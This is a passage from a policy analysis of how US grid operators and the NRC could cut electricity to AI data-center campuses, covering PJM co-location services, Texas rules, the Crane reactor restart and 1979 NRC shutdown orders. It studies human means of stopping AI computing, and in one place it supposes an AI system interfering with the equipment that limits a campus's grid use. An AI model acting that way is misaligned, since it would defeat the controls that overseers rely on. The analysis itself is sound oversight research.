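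The refusal may have made the campus easier to cut off, though FERC never gave that as an aim. Once the campus becomes an ordinary grid customer, its electricity has to cross the network that PPL owns and PJM operates, and they can interrupt it there. They could not interrupt the direct line.

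## The rules since 2025 for curtailing a campus beside a power plant

FERC rejected PJM's special terms for Susquehanna partly because they resembled general rules. In February 2025, FERC opened a case on what PJM's general rules should be. It ruled on December 18, 2025, and settled many of the details on June 18, 2026. Under the two orders, a company that wants a campus beside a power plant must choose how much grid power the campus may draw, and most choices require equipment that keeps the campus from drawing more. The orders give PJM several ways to cut off the campus's grid power, but much less control over power that comes straight from a reactor.

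### What FERC found wrong

PJM's tariff had no service for a campus that could limit its use of the grid. FERC found that this left plant owners without clear or consistent terms and could lead utilities to build unnecessary transmission lines. Planning the grid to meet a campus's full demand at all times makes little sense if the campus is willing to stop drawing grid power at busy times.

FERC also objected to PJM's older rules for behind-the-meter generation, which let customers subtract their own generators' output from their demand when PJM calculated transmission charges. PJM said these rules were meant for much smaller users, "like a warehouse with solar panels". A large data center could have used them to stay out of PJM's planning and still draw power from the grid whenever its generator failed. FERC has since accepted a 50-megawatt limit on the demand a customer can subtract at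 one location, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

Every plant with a co-located load must now name a transmission customer, the party that signs up for grid service on the campus's behalf. Depending on state law, this could be a utility, an intermediary, the plant's owner or the data center company. The requirement applies even if the campus will never draw grid power, and it covers plants that already supply a campus. FERC's only exception is for an owner that disconnects its plant from PJM's grid and supplies the campus as a separate system, which is not a workable option for a nuclear plant because it needs the grid.

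### The four services

Network service gives a campus the most access to the grid. The campus can draw its full demand at any time, and PJM plans transmission lines and buys generating capacity for all of it. The customer pays for all of it too, even if a reactor normally supplies most of the power. PJM can still order utilities to cut the campus off in an emergency, but only on the same terms as other customers with "firm" service, whose supply PJM interrupts last.

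Interim non-firm service is for customers waiting for network service. Until utilities finish the necessary grid upgrades, PJM can let the campus draw as much power as it judges the grid can reliably provide. The customer pays the network rate but no capacity charge, because PJM buys no generating capacity for it. When the upgrades are complete, the campus moves to network service automatically.

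With firm contract demand, the customer chooses a fixed number of megawatts. The campus has the same priority as a network customer up to that amount and no right to anything above it. PJM plans lines and buys capacity only for the contracted amount.

Non-firm contract demand lets a campus use spare transmission capacity. The customer reserves an amount for a period of an hour to a month, and PJM grants the reservation if enough capacity is available. A customer can combine this service with firm contract demand, but not with network service. A customer whose campus will draw nothing from the grid must still take non-firm contract demand, at zero megawatts.

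A customer that reserves nothing from the grid still pays for two services based on the campus's full demand. These are regulation, which balances supply and demand from moment to moment, and black start, which restarts the grid after a blackout. Utilities wanted a further charge because the campus stays synchronized with the grid. FERC declined to add one in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), saying that the utilities had listed the benefits of synchronization without showing what it costs to provide them. For now, the decision favors Constellation in its dispute with the utilities over who should pay for the grid, though FERC invited new filings if many customers end up reserving little or nothing.

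PJM will curtail the interim and non-firm services first. It can do so when transmission lines run short of capacity, or before it calls on the customers it pays to reduce their demand as an emergency approaches. Developers and clean energy groups wanted the tariff to list the exact triggers so that companies could estimate how often a campus would lose power. FERC required only that the tariff state the order of priority, and left the details to PJM's manuals and individual service agreements to give PJM flexibility in an emergency.

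### A 500-megawatt campus when its reactor trips

Suppose a 1,200-megawatt reactor supplies 500 megawatts to the campus beside it and sends the other 700 to the grid. If the reactor trips, the grid loses 700 megawatts at once. If the campus then switches to grid power, PJM has to supply another 500 megawatts.

The table shows the most the campus could draw from the grid after the trip, using illustrative contract sizes. The last column assumes PJM has curtailed all non-firm service but has not begun cutting off firm customers.

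| Service | Grid power in normal conditions | Grid power after PJM curtails non-firm service |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Interim service, with 300 MW available | 300 MW | 0 MW |
| Firm contract demand of 200 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand, with 300 MW reserved | 300 MW | 0 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand at zero | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 200 MW firm and 300 MW non-firm | 500 MW | 200 MW |

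The campus has to cover any shortfall with backup generation or do less computing. A campus with 200 megawatts of firm service could keep its most important machines running and shut down the rest.

The 300-megawatt non-firm reservation helps only if the customer made it before the reactor went offline. That is easy for a planned refuelling outage, which one reservation of the maximum length could roughly cover. But a reactor can also trip without warning, and losing a large one could itself cause the shortage that leads PJM to curtail non-firm service. Non-firm service is therefore a reasonable way to cover planned outages but a poor substitute for backup generation.

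PJM proposed to offer non-firm service only while the generator was out, and to require customers to sign up for enough of it to cover the campus's full demand. Even a customer that wanted no grid power for its 500-megawatt campus would have had to apply for 500 megawatts of non-firm service. FERC rejected both proposals because the new services were supposed to reward campuses that could do without the grid. PJM's market monitor warned that the system would become unmanageable if many data centers relied on non-firm service. FERC replied that such a service inherently involves frequent curtailment, and that customers who dislike it can buy firm service.

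### Curtailing the campus while the reactor runs

The grid can also run short of power while the reactor is working normally. What PJM can do then depends on whether the campus has a right to keep the reactor's power.

When PJM curtails a campus on interim service, the campus cannot draw on the plant next door if that plant is a capacity resource, meaning its owner has committed its output to PJM. In December FERC had said such a campus might keep its direct supply if the tariff allowed. PJM then argued that it has first call on a capacity resource when power is short, and that even full network customers have no right to keep a neighboring plant for themselves. Developers objected that companies would pay for their own generators and then lose access to them when they most needed the power. FERC sided with PJM in June but made an exception for generators that have no grid connection service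 yet, or only provisional service.

The exception is unlikely to help a campus beside an established reactor whose owner sells capacity to PJM. In the 500-megawatt example, PJM could order the campus to stop using the reactor's power so that all 1,200 megawatts go to the grid. The campus would have to switch to backup generation even though nothing was wrong with the reactor.

Contract demand works differently because the plant's owner dedicates part of its output to the campus, and curtailment reduces only what the campus takes from the grid. When Vistra asked FERC to let campuses with a contract demand of zero megawatts start early, it argued that a customer who reserves no transmission service has no service to curtail. Vistra had a commercial interest in a quick start, but its argument seems right. Such a campus would lose its normal supply if the reactor tripped, but PJM would have little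 ability to curtail it while the reactor ran.

### The equipment and the penalties

FERC now requires equipment to prevent the kind of unauthorized grid use that occurred at Susquehanna in 2023. Customers taking interim service or either kind of contract demand must have controls that keep the campus from drawing more grid power than it is permitted. PJM had proposed to exempt customers with firm contract demand and rely on penalties, but FERC doubted that penalties alone would work.

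One option is a special protection scheme, which detects a problem such as a tripped generator and automatically responds, for example by disconnecting the campus. FERC requires any such scheme to be fully redundant, with a separate one that can take over completely if the first fails or is down for maintenance. The customer can propose a design and pays for the studies. PJM and the local transmission owner must approve the design, and they decide how many devices are necessary and whether to put them on the plant's side of the point of interconnection or the utility's. FERC declined to settle who should own the equipment, so ownership may vary by campus.

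PJM wanted to bar a customer from the new services after a single failure to follow a curtailment instruction, but FERC considered that too strict. Instead, PJM will end the agreement for that campus after a second failure, though the customer can keep its agreements for other sites. If the protective equipment malfunctions, PJM will suspend service for up to 120 days the first time and end the agreement the second time. The customer can then ask for network service, but must wait for any grid upgrades this requires.

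The effect of losing an agreement is less clear for a campus that runs on a reactor. The direct supply uses no grid service, but FERC requires every co-located campus to have a transmission arrangement, even at zero megawatts. A campus that lost its arrangement might therefore also lose its right to the reactor's power. If so, the threat would be real but slow, and would depend on repeated violations.

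A campus that draws more than its limit for at least one five-minute interval in an hour also has to pay a charge for that hour, at twice the rate for firm contract demand. Further charges apply if this happens repeatedly. PJM thought that many data center customers would rather pay such charges than reduce their demand. That seems plausible for a company whose computers are worth far more to it than the cost of their electricity.

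Developers argued that PJM didn't need a ban because transmission owners could disconnect a campus manually. PJM answered that cutting a large load suddenly and without coordination could have "disastrous and dangerous cascading system effects". Neither side disputed that a utility could disconnect a campus. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative asked FERC to consider protecting utilities from damages claims if they had to do so, but FERC found that the cooperative had not shown a need for this protection. A utility asked to disconnect a campus for an unusual reason would probably want to know who would pay if a court later ruled against the decision.

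### When the services begin

FERC has required PJM more than once to revise its proposals for the new services, which need detailed tariff language and a start date. In April 2026, FERC accepted PJM's procedures for using new generators to serve co-located loads but rejected a change to the definition of co-located load, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). The June order required another round of filings by August 17, 2026.

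PJM had asked to start all three new services on June 1, 2029. It said it needed time to include firm contract demand in its capacity auctions and to change its software, which treats all load as network load and cannot yet distinguish a campus's firm supply from its non-firm supply. PJM also wanted customers with both kinds of supply to use separate feeders, the cables that leave a substation, so that it could cut one without the other. FERC was not persuaded that separate cables were necessary. It also found the case for waiting until 2029 too vague and told PJM to consider starting the interim and non-firm services sooner. Constellation had wanted interim service to begin by June 2027.

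FERC issued orders about large loads to the six regional grid operators on the same day as the June co-location order. It limited PJM's order to integrating loads that are not co-located with generation, because the separate co-location case already dealt with those that are, but it also asked PJM about terms for generators that serve co-located loads. For large loads that are not co-located, it proposed a threshold of 50 megawatts and asked whether PJM should offer services like the new ones to any large customer willing to limit its use of the grid.

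Customers of the co-location services choose a service that PJM can interrupt, usually to start sooner or pay less. Because they choose it, these services avoid some of the problems over state jurisdiction that helped defeat PJM's separate curtailment plan in October 2026. A company that does not want interruptible service can choose network service and wait for the upgrades.

### Texas and the Comanche Peak plant

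Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. The state legislature set rules for large customers in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025 and generally applies to sites with a demand of at least 75 megawatts.

Under the law, ERCOT must study the effect on the grid before a new large customer can connect behind the meter of an existing power plant that ERCOT had registered as a stand-alone generator by September 1, 2025. The state's Public Utility Commission can then approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions. It can require the customer to reduce its demand during certain events, or require the plant to make its power available to the grid. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead.

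Other provisions cover large customers whether or not they sit beside a plant. Utilities must arrange in advance for equipment that can cut the load of large customers connecting after 2025 when a shortage forces the utilities to cut off firm customers. As an emergency approaches, ERCOT can also require large customers with substantial backup generation to either use it or reduce their demand. A data center can comply by switching to its own generators, which keep its computers running.

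Because Comanche Peak, Vistra's two-reactor plant southwest of Fort Worth, has operated since the 1990s, a new data center wired directly to it would need the state's review. With the right condition in place, Texas could require the campus to give up the reactors' power during a shortage while both reactors kept running. PJM could do the same to a campus on interim service, but probably not to one that takes contract demand at zero megawatts. If Vistra instead supplied the data center over the public grid, the review of direct connections would not apply, but the other rules for large customers would.

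Texas may therefore have the stronger authority over a campus that runs entirely on a reactor. That authority depends on the conditions the commission sets before the campus opens. If the commission approves a plant without any, ERCOT would have only its general emergency powers.

### Using these powers for another purpose

The ordinary curtailment rules would not fit a case in which a government wanted to stop a campus because of what its AI systems were doing, while the grid had plenty of power. PJM can curtail non-firm service when generation or transmission is short, and FERC gave it flexibility over the details so that it could keep the grid reliable.

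The most promising wording is in PJM's proposal, in which PJM reserved the right to curtail the three new services for repairs and where continued service "would endanger persons or property". FERC approved PJM's order of curtailment without discussing that clause. Read literally, the clause might cover a campus whose computers were about to cause serious harm, since cutting the power could prevent the harm.

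That reading is probably too generous. The clause appears beside repairs to lines and substations, which suggests that it covers dangers from the electrical system, such as a damaged line that could start a fire. FERC's standard transmission tariff has long contained similar wording for ordinary network service, as a safety provision for utilities. PJM also said it would use the right without discrimination. Cutting off one data center because of its software, while serving an electrically identical one nearby, would be hard to reconcile with that promise or with the Federal Power Act's ban on undue discrimination.

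Texas law has a similar limitation. The commission can impose conditions on a direct connection to protect grid reliability, and the emergency provisions apply only during a shortage. These rules don't give ERCOT a role in judging whether an AI system is safe.

The two purposes could overlap. If an AI system made a campus's demand swing violently, or interfered with the equipment that limits its grid use, PJM would have an ordinary reliability reason to act. It would not need to decide whether the AI was dangerous in other ways, but it would have to identify a real electrical problem. An invented one would invite a legal challenge.

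A legal challenge to an unlawful cutoff might come too late to stop it. A utility can open a breaker in moments, while FERC cases take months. A court could act faster, but probably not before the campus had switched to backup generation. The cutoff might work for a while, although PJM and the utilities would have good reason to refuse to take part.

A government that wanted dependable authority to cut off a campus would do better to establish it in advance. PJM could propose a tariff clause that let it cut service at the request of a named public body, and FERC would have to decide whether the clause was just and reasonable and within FERC's jurisdiction. Even if a president pressed the commissioners to approve it, they would have to defend the decision in court. The clause would also need to cover electricity supplied directly by the plant, or a campus that took nothing from the grid could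 keep running on its reactor.

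## The Crane restart and other nuclear contracts delivered over the grid

Most of the nuclear power that technology companies have contracted for will reach them over the public grid. The best-known example is Microsoft's deal for power from the former Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. The deal involves no direct line from the plant to a Microsoft data center.

### What Microsoft bought

Constellation closed the reactor in September 2019 for economic reasons and has since renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. Constellation (2024) announced the restart along with a 20-year power purchase agreement, its largest so far, that would add about 835 megawatts to the grid. Microsoft would buy energy from Crane to help "match" the power its data centers in PJM's territory use with carbon-free energy. Matching is a form of accounting in which Microsoft can count each megawatt-hour that Crane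 sends to the grid against one that a data center draws from it elsewhere.

Constellation did not give a price. *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says the technology companies buying power from two of the three US plants being restarted will pay a premium, but it does not give the amount.

Microsoft signed the contract about three years before Crane could generate any power. Its data centers in the region have run on grid power in the meantime, and would continue to do so if the reactor never started.

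### What a closed reactor needs before it can run

The owner of a closed US reactor certifies to the NRC that it has shut the reactor permanently and removed the fuel. Once the NRC has docketed both certifications, the owner keeps the license but may no longer run the reactor or put fuel in it. The NRC's position in 2021 was that its regulations set out no particular way to reverse this, but that no statute or regulation prohibits it, as quoted in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* by Moore, Constellation's licensing lead for the project.

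Constellation has therefore asked for one exemption and three license amendments. The exemption would let it withdraw the two certifications. The amendments would restore the reactor's operating limits, emergency plan and security plan, all of which Constellation had cut back for a site that only stores spent fuel.

The NRC is reviewing the four requests together. It accepted them for review in February 2026 and invited hearing requests, but said that acceptance did not indicate whether it would approve the amendments. In April, Epstein challenged the amendments in *Petition to Intervene* (2026) and quoted the NRC's statement that it was offering no hearing on the exemption. Opponents can therefore seek a hearing on how Crane would operate, but not on the exemption Constellation needs before it can load fuel.

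According to Moore, Constellation had drained and de-energized most of the plant's major systems but had not removed any major components. The plant needs new main power transformers, and Constellation has had to rebuild the training program and get the control-room simulator recertified.

### Where the restart stands

Constellation originally planned to restart Crane in 2028 but now expects to do so in the second half of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the NRC approved a separate amendment that Constellation had requested so that it could receive and store new fuel at the site. Loading the fuel into the reactor is a later step.

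In September 2026 the NRC and the Department of Energy's lending office found that the Crane restart would have no significant environmental impact, so the NRC does not need to prepare a longer environmental impact statement. Constellation said the project was ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

The environmental finding does not give Constellation permission to run the reactor. Moore lists several further steps:

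1. Constellation holds an emergency exercise in February 2027, which the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluate.
2. The NRC completes its inspections, including those of the restored security plan.
3. Constellation sends the NRC a letter on its readiness to operate and the work still to do.
4. The NRC approves the exemption and the amendments, which Moore calls the "green light".
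5. Constellation withdraws the two certifications and can then load fuel.

The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. The Palisades plant in Michigan has come closest. Its owner, Holtec, had begun the fuel-loading process by the end of August, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Fuel loading process begins at Palisades* (2026). That is good evidence that the NRC is willing to let a closed reactor return to service, and Constellation can follow the same route.

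FERC had a smaller part in the Crane restart. PJM agreed to reconnect the plant from 2027 but found that the grid upgrades needed to deliver its full output might not be finished until after 2030. To avoid the wait, Constellation asked FERC to let it transfer 760 megawatts of capacity interconnection rights from two old units at Eddystone, an oil and gas plant near Philadelphia. FERC agreed on June 1, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Constellation's executives had said a refusal would not stop the restart, but it could have limited how much power Crane delivered, according to Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026).

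### Why refusing a restart is easier than ordering a shutdown

Constellation has to show that Crane meets the rules for an operating reactor, and it cannot legally load fuel until the NRC agrees. The NRC can therefore keep the plant closed by withholding its final approval, without identifying a danger or issuing an order. After the restart, the NRC will have to act to stop the reactor, and it will need legal grounds to do so.

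A refusal would also do less damage than a shutdown order in 2028. Crane produces no electricity today, and its spent fuel is in dry storage, so keeping the reactor closed takes no power from the grid and leaves no hot core to cool. A shutdown in 2028 would remove 835 megawatts that PJM and its customers might by then rely on.

The NRC can also demand more safety measures before a restart. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the federal money for these restarts should go toward addressing safety risks, since most US plants were designed for the natural disasters of an earlier climate. If the NRC agreed, it could make better flood protection a condition of approval, and Constellation would have to pay for it or leave the reactor closed. For an operating reactor, the NRC's rules usually require it to show that a new safety requirement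 would bring a substantial benefit that justifies the cost.

This advantage has limits. The NRC has to judge the requests under its safety, security and environmental rules, and Constellation could sue over an unlawful refusal or an unreasonable delay. The advantage also shrinks as the work proceeds. A refusal in late 2027 would idle a rebuilt plant with a trained workforce and a federal loan, whereas in 2024 it would have stopped only a plan. Much of the pressure against stopping a running reactor will therefore build up before the reactor starts.

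The NRC will have to decide within a few years whether to renew Crane's license again. The license expires in April 2034, but a 20-year contract that began in 2027 would last until 2047. NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* says that Constellation plans to apply for the renewal in early 2029. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an existing license stays in force while an agency considers a renewal application that the owner filed on time. The reactor could therefore keep running after April 2034 even if the NRC had not yet decided, although it can't restart in 2027 without the NRC's approval.

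These powers all apply to the reactor. Refusing the restart would not cut off electricity to any data center that Microsoft already runs, though a tighter electricity supply could slow the construction of new ones. A refusal might have affected data centers more directly if FERC had accepted PJM's plan to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation, because it could have left a buyer without generation to count toward that requirement.

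### If the NRC ordered Crane to shut in 2028

Suppose Crane restarts and the NRC later orders it to shut down while it is running at full power. The grid would lose 835 megawatts, and other power plants would increase their output to replace it. PJM keeps reserves for the sudden loss of a large generator, and each Susquehanna reactor is about 50 percent larger than Crane. On a hot summer afternoon, when PJM's customers use around 160,000 megawatts, Crane would supply about half a percent of that. Microsoft's servers would almost certainly keep running without switching to their batteries.

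A shutdown at Crane could cut off a server's grid power only indirectly, if it came during a severe shortage and PJM had to order utilities to disconnect customers. Microsoft's contract for Crane's output would not affect which customers lost power.

Microsoft would lose the energy it had contracted for. Constellation says the reactor ran at maximum capacity 96.3 percent of the time in its last year of operation. At that rate, Crane would produce about 7 million megawatt-hours a year, or roughly 19,000 a day. Microsoft would have to buy carbon-free energy from other plants or match less of its consumption with carbon-free energy.

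The effect on Microsoft's costs depends on contract terms that the companies have not published. Buyers under these agreements commonly pay only for electricity that the plant delivers. If Microsoft's contract works that way, Microsoft would stop paying Constellation but would lose the contract's protection against rising market prices. If the contract price were above the market price, Microsoft would at first save about $70 million a year for every $10 per megawatt-hour of difference.

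An order to close Crane would therefore be a poor way to pressure Microsoft into stopping its computers. Constellation would lose its revenue from the plant, and other customers in the region might pay more for electricity, but Microsoft's bill could fall.

### Similar contracts with Google, Meta and Amazon

Several other contracts, including the one Talen and Amazon signed in 2025, have the same basic form. Google will buy most of the output of Duane Arnold, a closed reactor in Iowa. Its owner, NextEra Energy, still needs the NRC's approval and expects to restart it around the end of 2028 or early 2029, according to The Next Web's *US closes $1.9bn loan to restart the Iowa nuclear plant powering Google*. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy the output of Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois, starting in 2027.

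In the fall of 2026, Amazon signed a contract to support an expansion of Calvert Cliffs, an operating 1,790-megawatt plant in Maryland (Mirza, 2026, *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant*). Days later, Google agreed to support upgrades at 11 of Constellation's reactors in PJM's territory (Patel, 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*).

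| Plant | Buyer | What the contract covers | Length | Reactors now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duane Arnold | Google | Most of 615 MW | 25 years | Closed since 2020 |
| Clinton | Meta | About 1,121 MW | 20 years | Running |
| Calvert Cliffs | Amazon | Supports a 190 MW expansion | 20 years | Running |
| 11 reactors in PJM | Google | 890 MW from upgrades | 20 years | Running |

Of these, only Duane Arnold is like Crane in that the NRC could prevent all of the promised generation by withholding approval. At the plants already running, the NRC's approval matters mainly for the additional output. Raising a reactor's licensed power requires a license amendment, but if the NRC refused one, the reactor would keep running at its current power.

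Regulators would find it especially hard to use Google's upgrade contract against the company. The contract's 890 megawatts are spread over 11 reactors, an average of 81 each. If the NRC shut one reactor, Google would lose about an eleventh of what it had bought, while the grid would lose the reactor's entire output.

Constellation is also moving toward contracts that depend less on any single plant. In November 2026 it was pursuing deals that combine its existing reactors with batteries, other generation and demand response (customers agreeing to use less power when supply is tight), according to Martucci (2026), *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*.

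### The government as a lender

The federal government has lent money for all three restarts. The Department of Energy lent Constellation up to $1 billion for Crane in November 2025. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE issues $1.9 billion loan for NextEra's Duane Arnold restart* (2026) puts the other two loans at $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold and $1.5 billion for Palisades, for a total of up to $4.4 billion. The department's page on Crane, *EDF Project*, says the restart will power data centers and help win "the AI race".

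The Department of Energy, which is the lender, and the NRC, which regulates safety, are separate agencies. Congress created the NRC in 1974 so that the agency responsible for reactor safety would not also promote nuclear power. The Department of Energy cannot approve Crane's restart on the NRC's behalf, and its loan does not prevent the NRC from ordering a shutdown later.

The separation is less complete in practice. The department's lending office worked with the NRC on Crane's environmental assessment, which came out ten months after the office closed the loan. Agencies often share such reviews to avoid duplicate work, but here a lender helped prepare a document that its borrower needed. The NRC's independence from the White House is also open to doubt. E&E News reported in January 2026 that President Trump had replaced the agency's chair while remaking the agency, and in February it published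 an article headlined "How the NRC lost its independence".

The Energy Department's $1 billion loan is probably a modest obstacle to stopping Crane, because Constellation owns the country's largest nuclear fleet and could probably repay the loan from its other income if Crane closed. Constellation can borrow until September 2030 and must repay the loan by November 2055, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *DOE loan for TMI restart*. Repayment could therefore continue for 21 years after Crane's present license expires, which gives the department an interest in its renewal.

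The political commitment may matter more. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, welcomed the restart in 2024, and its Republican senator Dave McCormick praised the loan in a statement released by Constellation (2025). An official who wanted to close the plant would have to explain why the government was shutting down a project it had financed and politicians from both parties had supported.

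If inspectors found a serious safety fault, the loan would probably not prevent a shutdown, since an accident would cost the government far more. The loan would matter more in a doubtful case, such as when officials wanted to use a minor safety problem as grounds for acting against an AI company. Depending on the terms, the department might also be able to withhold any part of the loan that Constellation had not yet drawn. That would strain Constellation's restart budget, but Microsoft's data centers would continue to run on grid power.

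## Two times the NRC ordered reactors to shut: 1979 and 1987

Once a reactor like Crane is running, the NRC's strongest way to stop it is to order it to shut. In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut because of a mistake in their earthquake calculations. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut because operators were sleeping in the control room. Both times, the deadline was within about nine days of the NRC learning of the problem. In 1983 and 2001, the NRC came close to issuing similar orders but accepted weaker measures.

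### How an order works

Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC the power to issue orders, and section 2.202 of the NRC's rules sets the procedure. Under the text in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *§ 2.202 Orders*), the Commission, the panel of up to five members that heads the agency, can modify, suspend or revoke a reactor's license by serving an order on the owner. A senior official can sign the order for the Commission. Harold Denton, director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, signed the 1979 order for the Surry plant in Virginia after the commissioners had agreed to it.

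An order must describe either violations or "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that the NRC considers sufficient grounds. The NRC can therefore shut a reactor whose owner has broken no rule if it identifies a hazard.

An owner can ordinarily challenge an order before it takes effect, but an immediately effective order binds the owner before any hearing. To issue one, the NRC must find that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that a violation was willful, and it must give its reasons. According to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), its rules have allowed such orders since 1962, and the Administrative Procedure Act expressly authorizes them.

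The owner has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. It can also ask a presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect by arguing that the NRC relied on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must respond within five days, and the presiding officer generally rules within about 15 days. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order before ruling, so the reactor stays shut in the meantime.

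The owner must produce evidence first, and then the staff must persuade the presiding officer that "adequate evidence" supports the order. In a 2005 case, an NRC licensing board described adequate evidence as reliable and substantial evidence that can fall short of a preponderance. The NRC can therefore keep a reactor shut at this stage without proving that it is more likely right than wrong.

If the presiding officer sides with the staff, that ruling is the agency's final decision on whether the order takes effect immediately, and the owner would presumably have to go to federal court next. If the officer sides with the owner, the reactor still can't restart until the commissioners have considered the ruling. The NRC added these early challenges to its rules in 1992, so owners today have a quicker way to contest an order than the owners of Surry and Peach Bottom had.

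The procedure could change again. In May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The work is running late. In September 2026, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed many final rules for 2027, though none of their titles mentioned enforcement orders. The NRC separately revised its enforcement policy in February 2026 (NRC, 2026).

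### The earthquake error of 1979

The case began in October 1978 at the Beaver Valley plant in western Pennsylvania. Its operator, Duquesne Light, was rechecking pipes in an emergency cooling system and reported that some stresses exceeded the permitted limits. An NRC inspector asked whether the same mistake affected other systems, or even other plants.

The NRC took more than four months to find out. According to its *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, the inspector called the site repeatedly for more information. In December Duquesne Light reported that it had completed its corrective action. The inspector kept asking, and in January he sent headquarters a memo. In early February, staff discovered that nobody had formally transferred the question from the inspection office to the reactor office. Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that had designed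 the plant, would not send its proprietary calculations, so the NRC arranged for the firm to bring a computer run to a meeting.

At that meeting, on Thursday, March 8, 1979, the staff found the cause. An earthquake shakes a plant sideways and up and down, and both motions put loads on its pipes. Stone & Webster's program worked out the two loads separately and then added them with their plus and minus signs, so one could cancel the other. Suppose the sideways motion puts a load of 10 on a pipe support and the vertical motion a load of −8. The program would give a total of 2. But an engineer can't assume that the two peaks will arrive together and in opposite directions. The safe methods are to add the sizes, which gives 18, or to take the square root of the sum of the squares:

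√(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8

In this example, the program understates the load by a factor of at least six. In the Surry order, Denton (1979) wrote that adding loads with their signs was acceptable only with a far more complex analysis that tracks the shaking over time.

Stone & Webster had also designed Surry and told the NRC it had used the same version of the program there. The NRC telephoned Surry's owner, Virginia Electric and Power, on Friday, March 9, and again on Sunday. Duquesne Light stopped producing power at Beaver Valley that Friday. Over the weekend, NRC staff worked at Stone & Webster's offices in Boston while the firm devoted its computer full-time to new calculations. By Monday, early results showed problems in the Beaver Valley pipes themselves, whereas engineers had originally suspected only the supports.

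On Tuesday, March 13, staff in Boston confirmed that some stresses exceeded the limits. The NRC warned the owners that a decision was coming. Denton recommended shutting the reactors, the commissioners agreed, and the NRC issued its orders that day. Virginia Electric and Power had to bring Surry Unit 1 to cold shutdown within 48 hours of receiving its order. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) names the other reactors as Surry Unit 2, Beaver Valley Unit 1, Maine Yankee and FitzPatrick, in New York.

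The owners told the NRC that all five reactors would be in cold shutdown by 10:40 p.m. on March 15, a week after the meeting. Surry Unit 2 was already shut for repairs, and Duquesne Light had decided to put Beaver Valley into cold shutdown before the NRC made its final decision, so the orders did not have to stop all five.

### Acting on an inference

When the NRC ordered Surry to shut, it had not found any overstressed pipes there. It had found some at Beaver Valley and knew that both plants relied on the same faulty program. Denton wrote only that "a similar problem may be anticipated".

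The danger also depended on an earthquake occurring. Denton told Congress that the chance of one exceeding a plant's design level was between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year at each site. The NRC acted quickly because a single earthquake could both break a pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water and disable the emergency system meant to replace that water.

The accident at Three Mile Island began two weeks after the orders. The NRC at first let some other reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, keep running, and Senator Hart asked why it had treated the earthquake problem more severely. The NRC answered that the earthquake risk had seemed at least as high. It considered a repeat of Three Mile Island unlikely in the short term because that would require several failures in a particular sequence. After further review, the staff's recommendations led to temporary shutdowns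 at all the other Babcock & Wilcox plants.

The repairs suggest that the piping problem was real but smaller than the NRC had feared. At Beaver Valley, the new analysis indicated a need to change six pipe supports, add three shock absorbers and reinforce at least one connection. Maine Yankee's owner concluded that its pipes needed no changes. The earthquake risk was not just theoretical, though. On April 17, while Maine Yankee was shut, a magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck about 10 kilometers away. People in the control room felt it, but it did no damage, and the NRC concluded that the shaking had stayed below the level at which the plant would have had to shut.

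### Months to restart

The NRC let the reactors run again at different times, depending mainly on how long the new calculations took. It also collected estimates of what the owners were paying each day for replacement power, minus what they saved on nuclear fuel.

| Reactor | NRC allowed operation | Time since the order | Replacement power per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | May 24, 1979 | 72 days | $450,000 |
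| Beaver Valley 1 | August 1979 | About 5 months | $160,000 |
| FitzPatrick | August 14, 1979 | 154 days | $330,000 |
| Surry 1 | August 22, 1979 | 162 days | $340,000 |
| Surry 2 | Still shut for other repairs in October 1979 | Over 6 months | No estimate |

At those rates, the replacement power cost roughly $160 million in total.

The NRC had expected the shutdowns to be shorter. In April, Kenneke, an acting office director at the NRC, gave the commissioners a best-case schedule in which Maine Yankee would restart at the end of the month and the others by early June (*Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, 1979). Kenneke explained that Stone & Webster had more than 200 computer runs to repeat and that the NRC could do little to speed them up. When a result came out too high, the owners preferred more detailed analysis to strengthening the pipe. Kenneke thought they feared that new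 hardware would count as a change to the plant and require a hearing before restart.

FitzPatrick's owner asked the NRC to withdraw its order immediately, arguing that the area had few earthquakes and that the shutdown was doing harm. At the time, the owner had completed only 14 of its 95 computer analyses. The NRC kept the order in place for another four and a half months.

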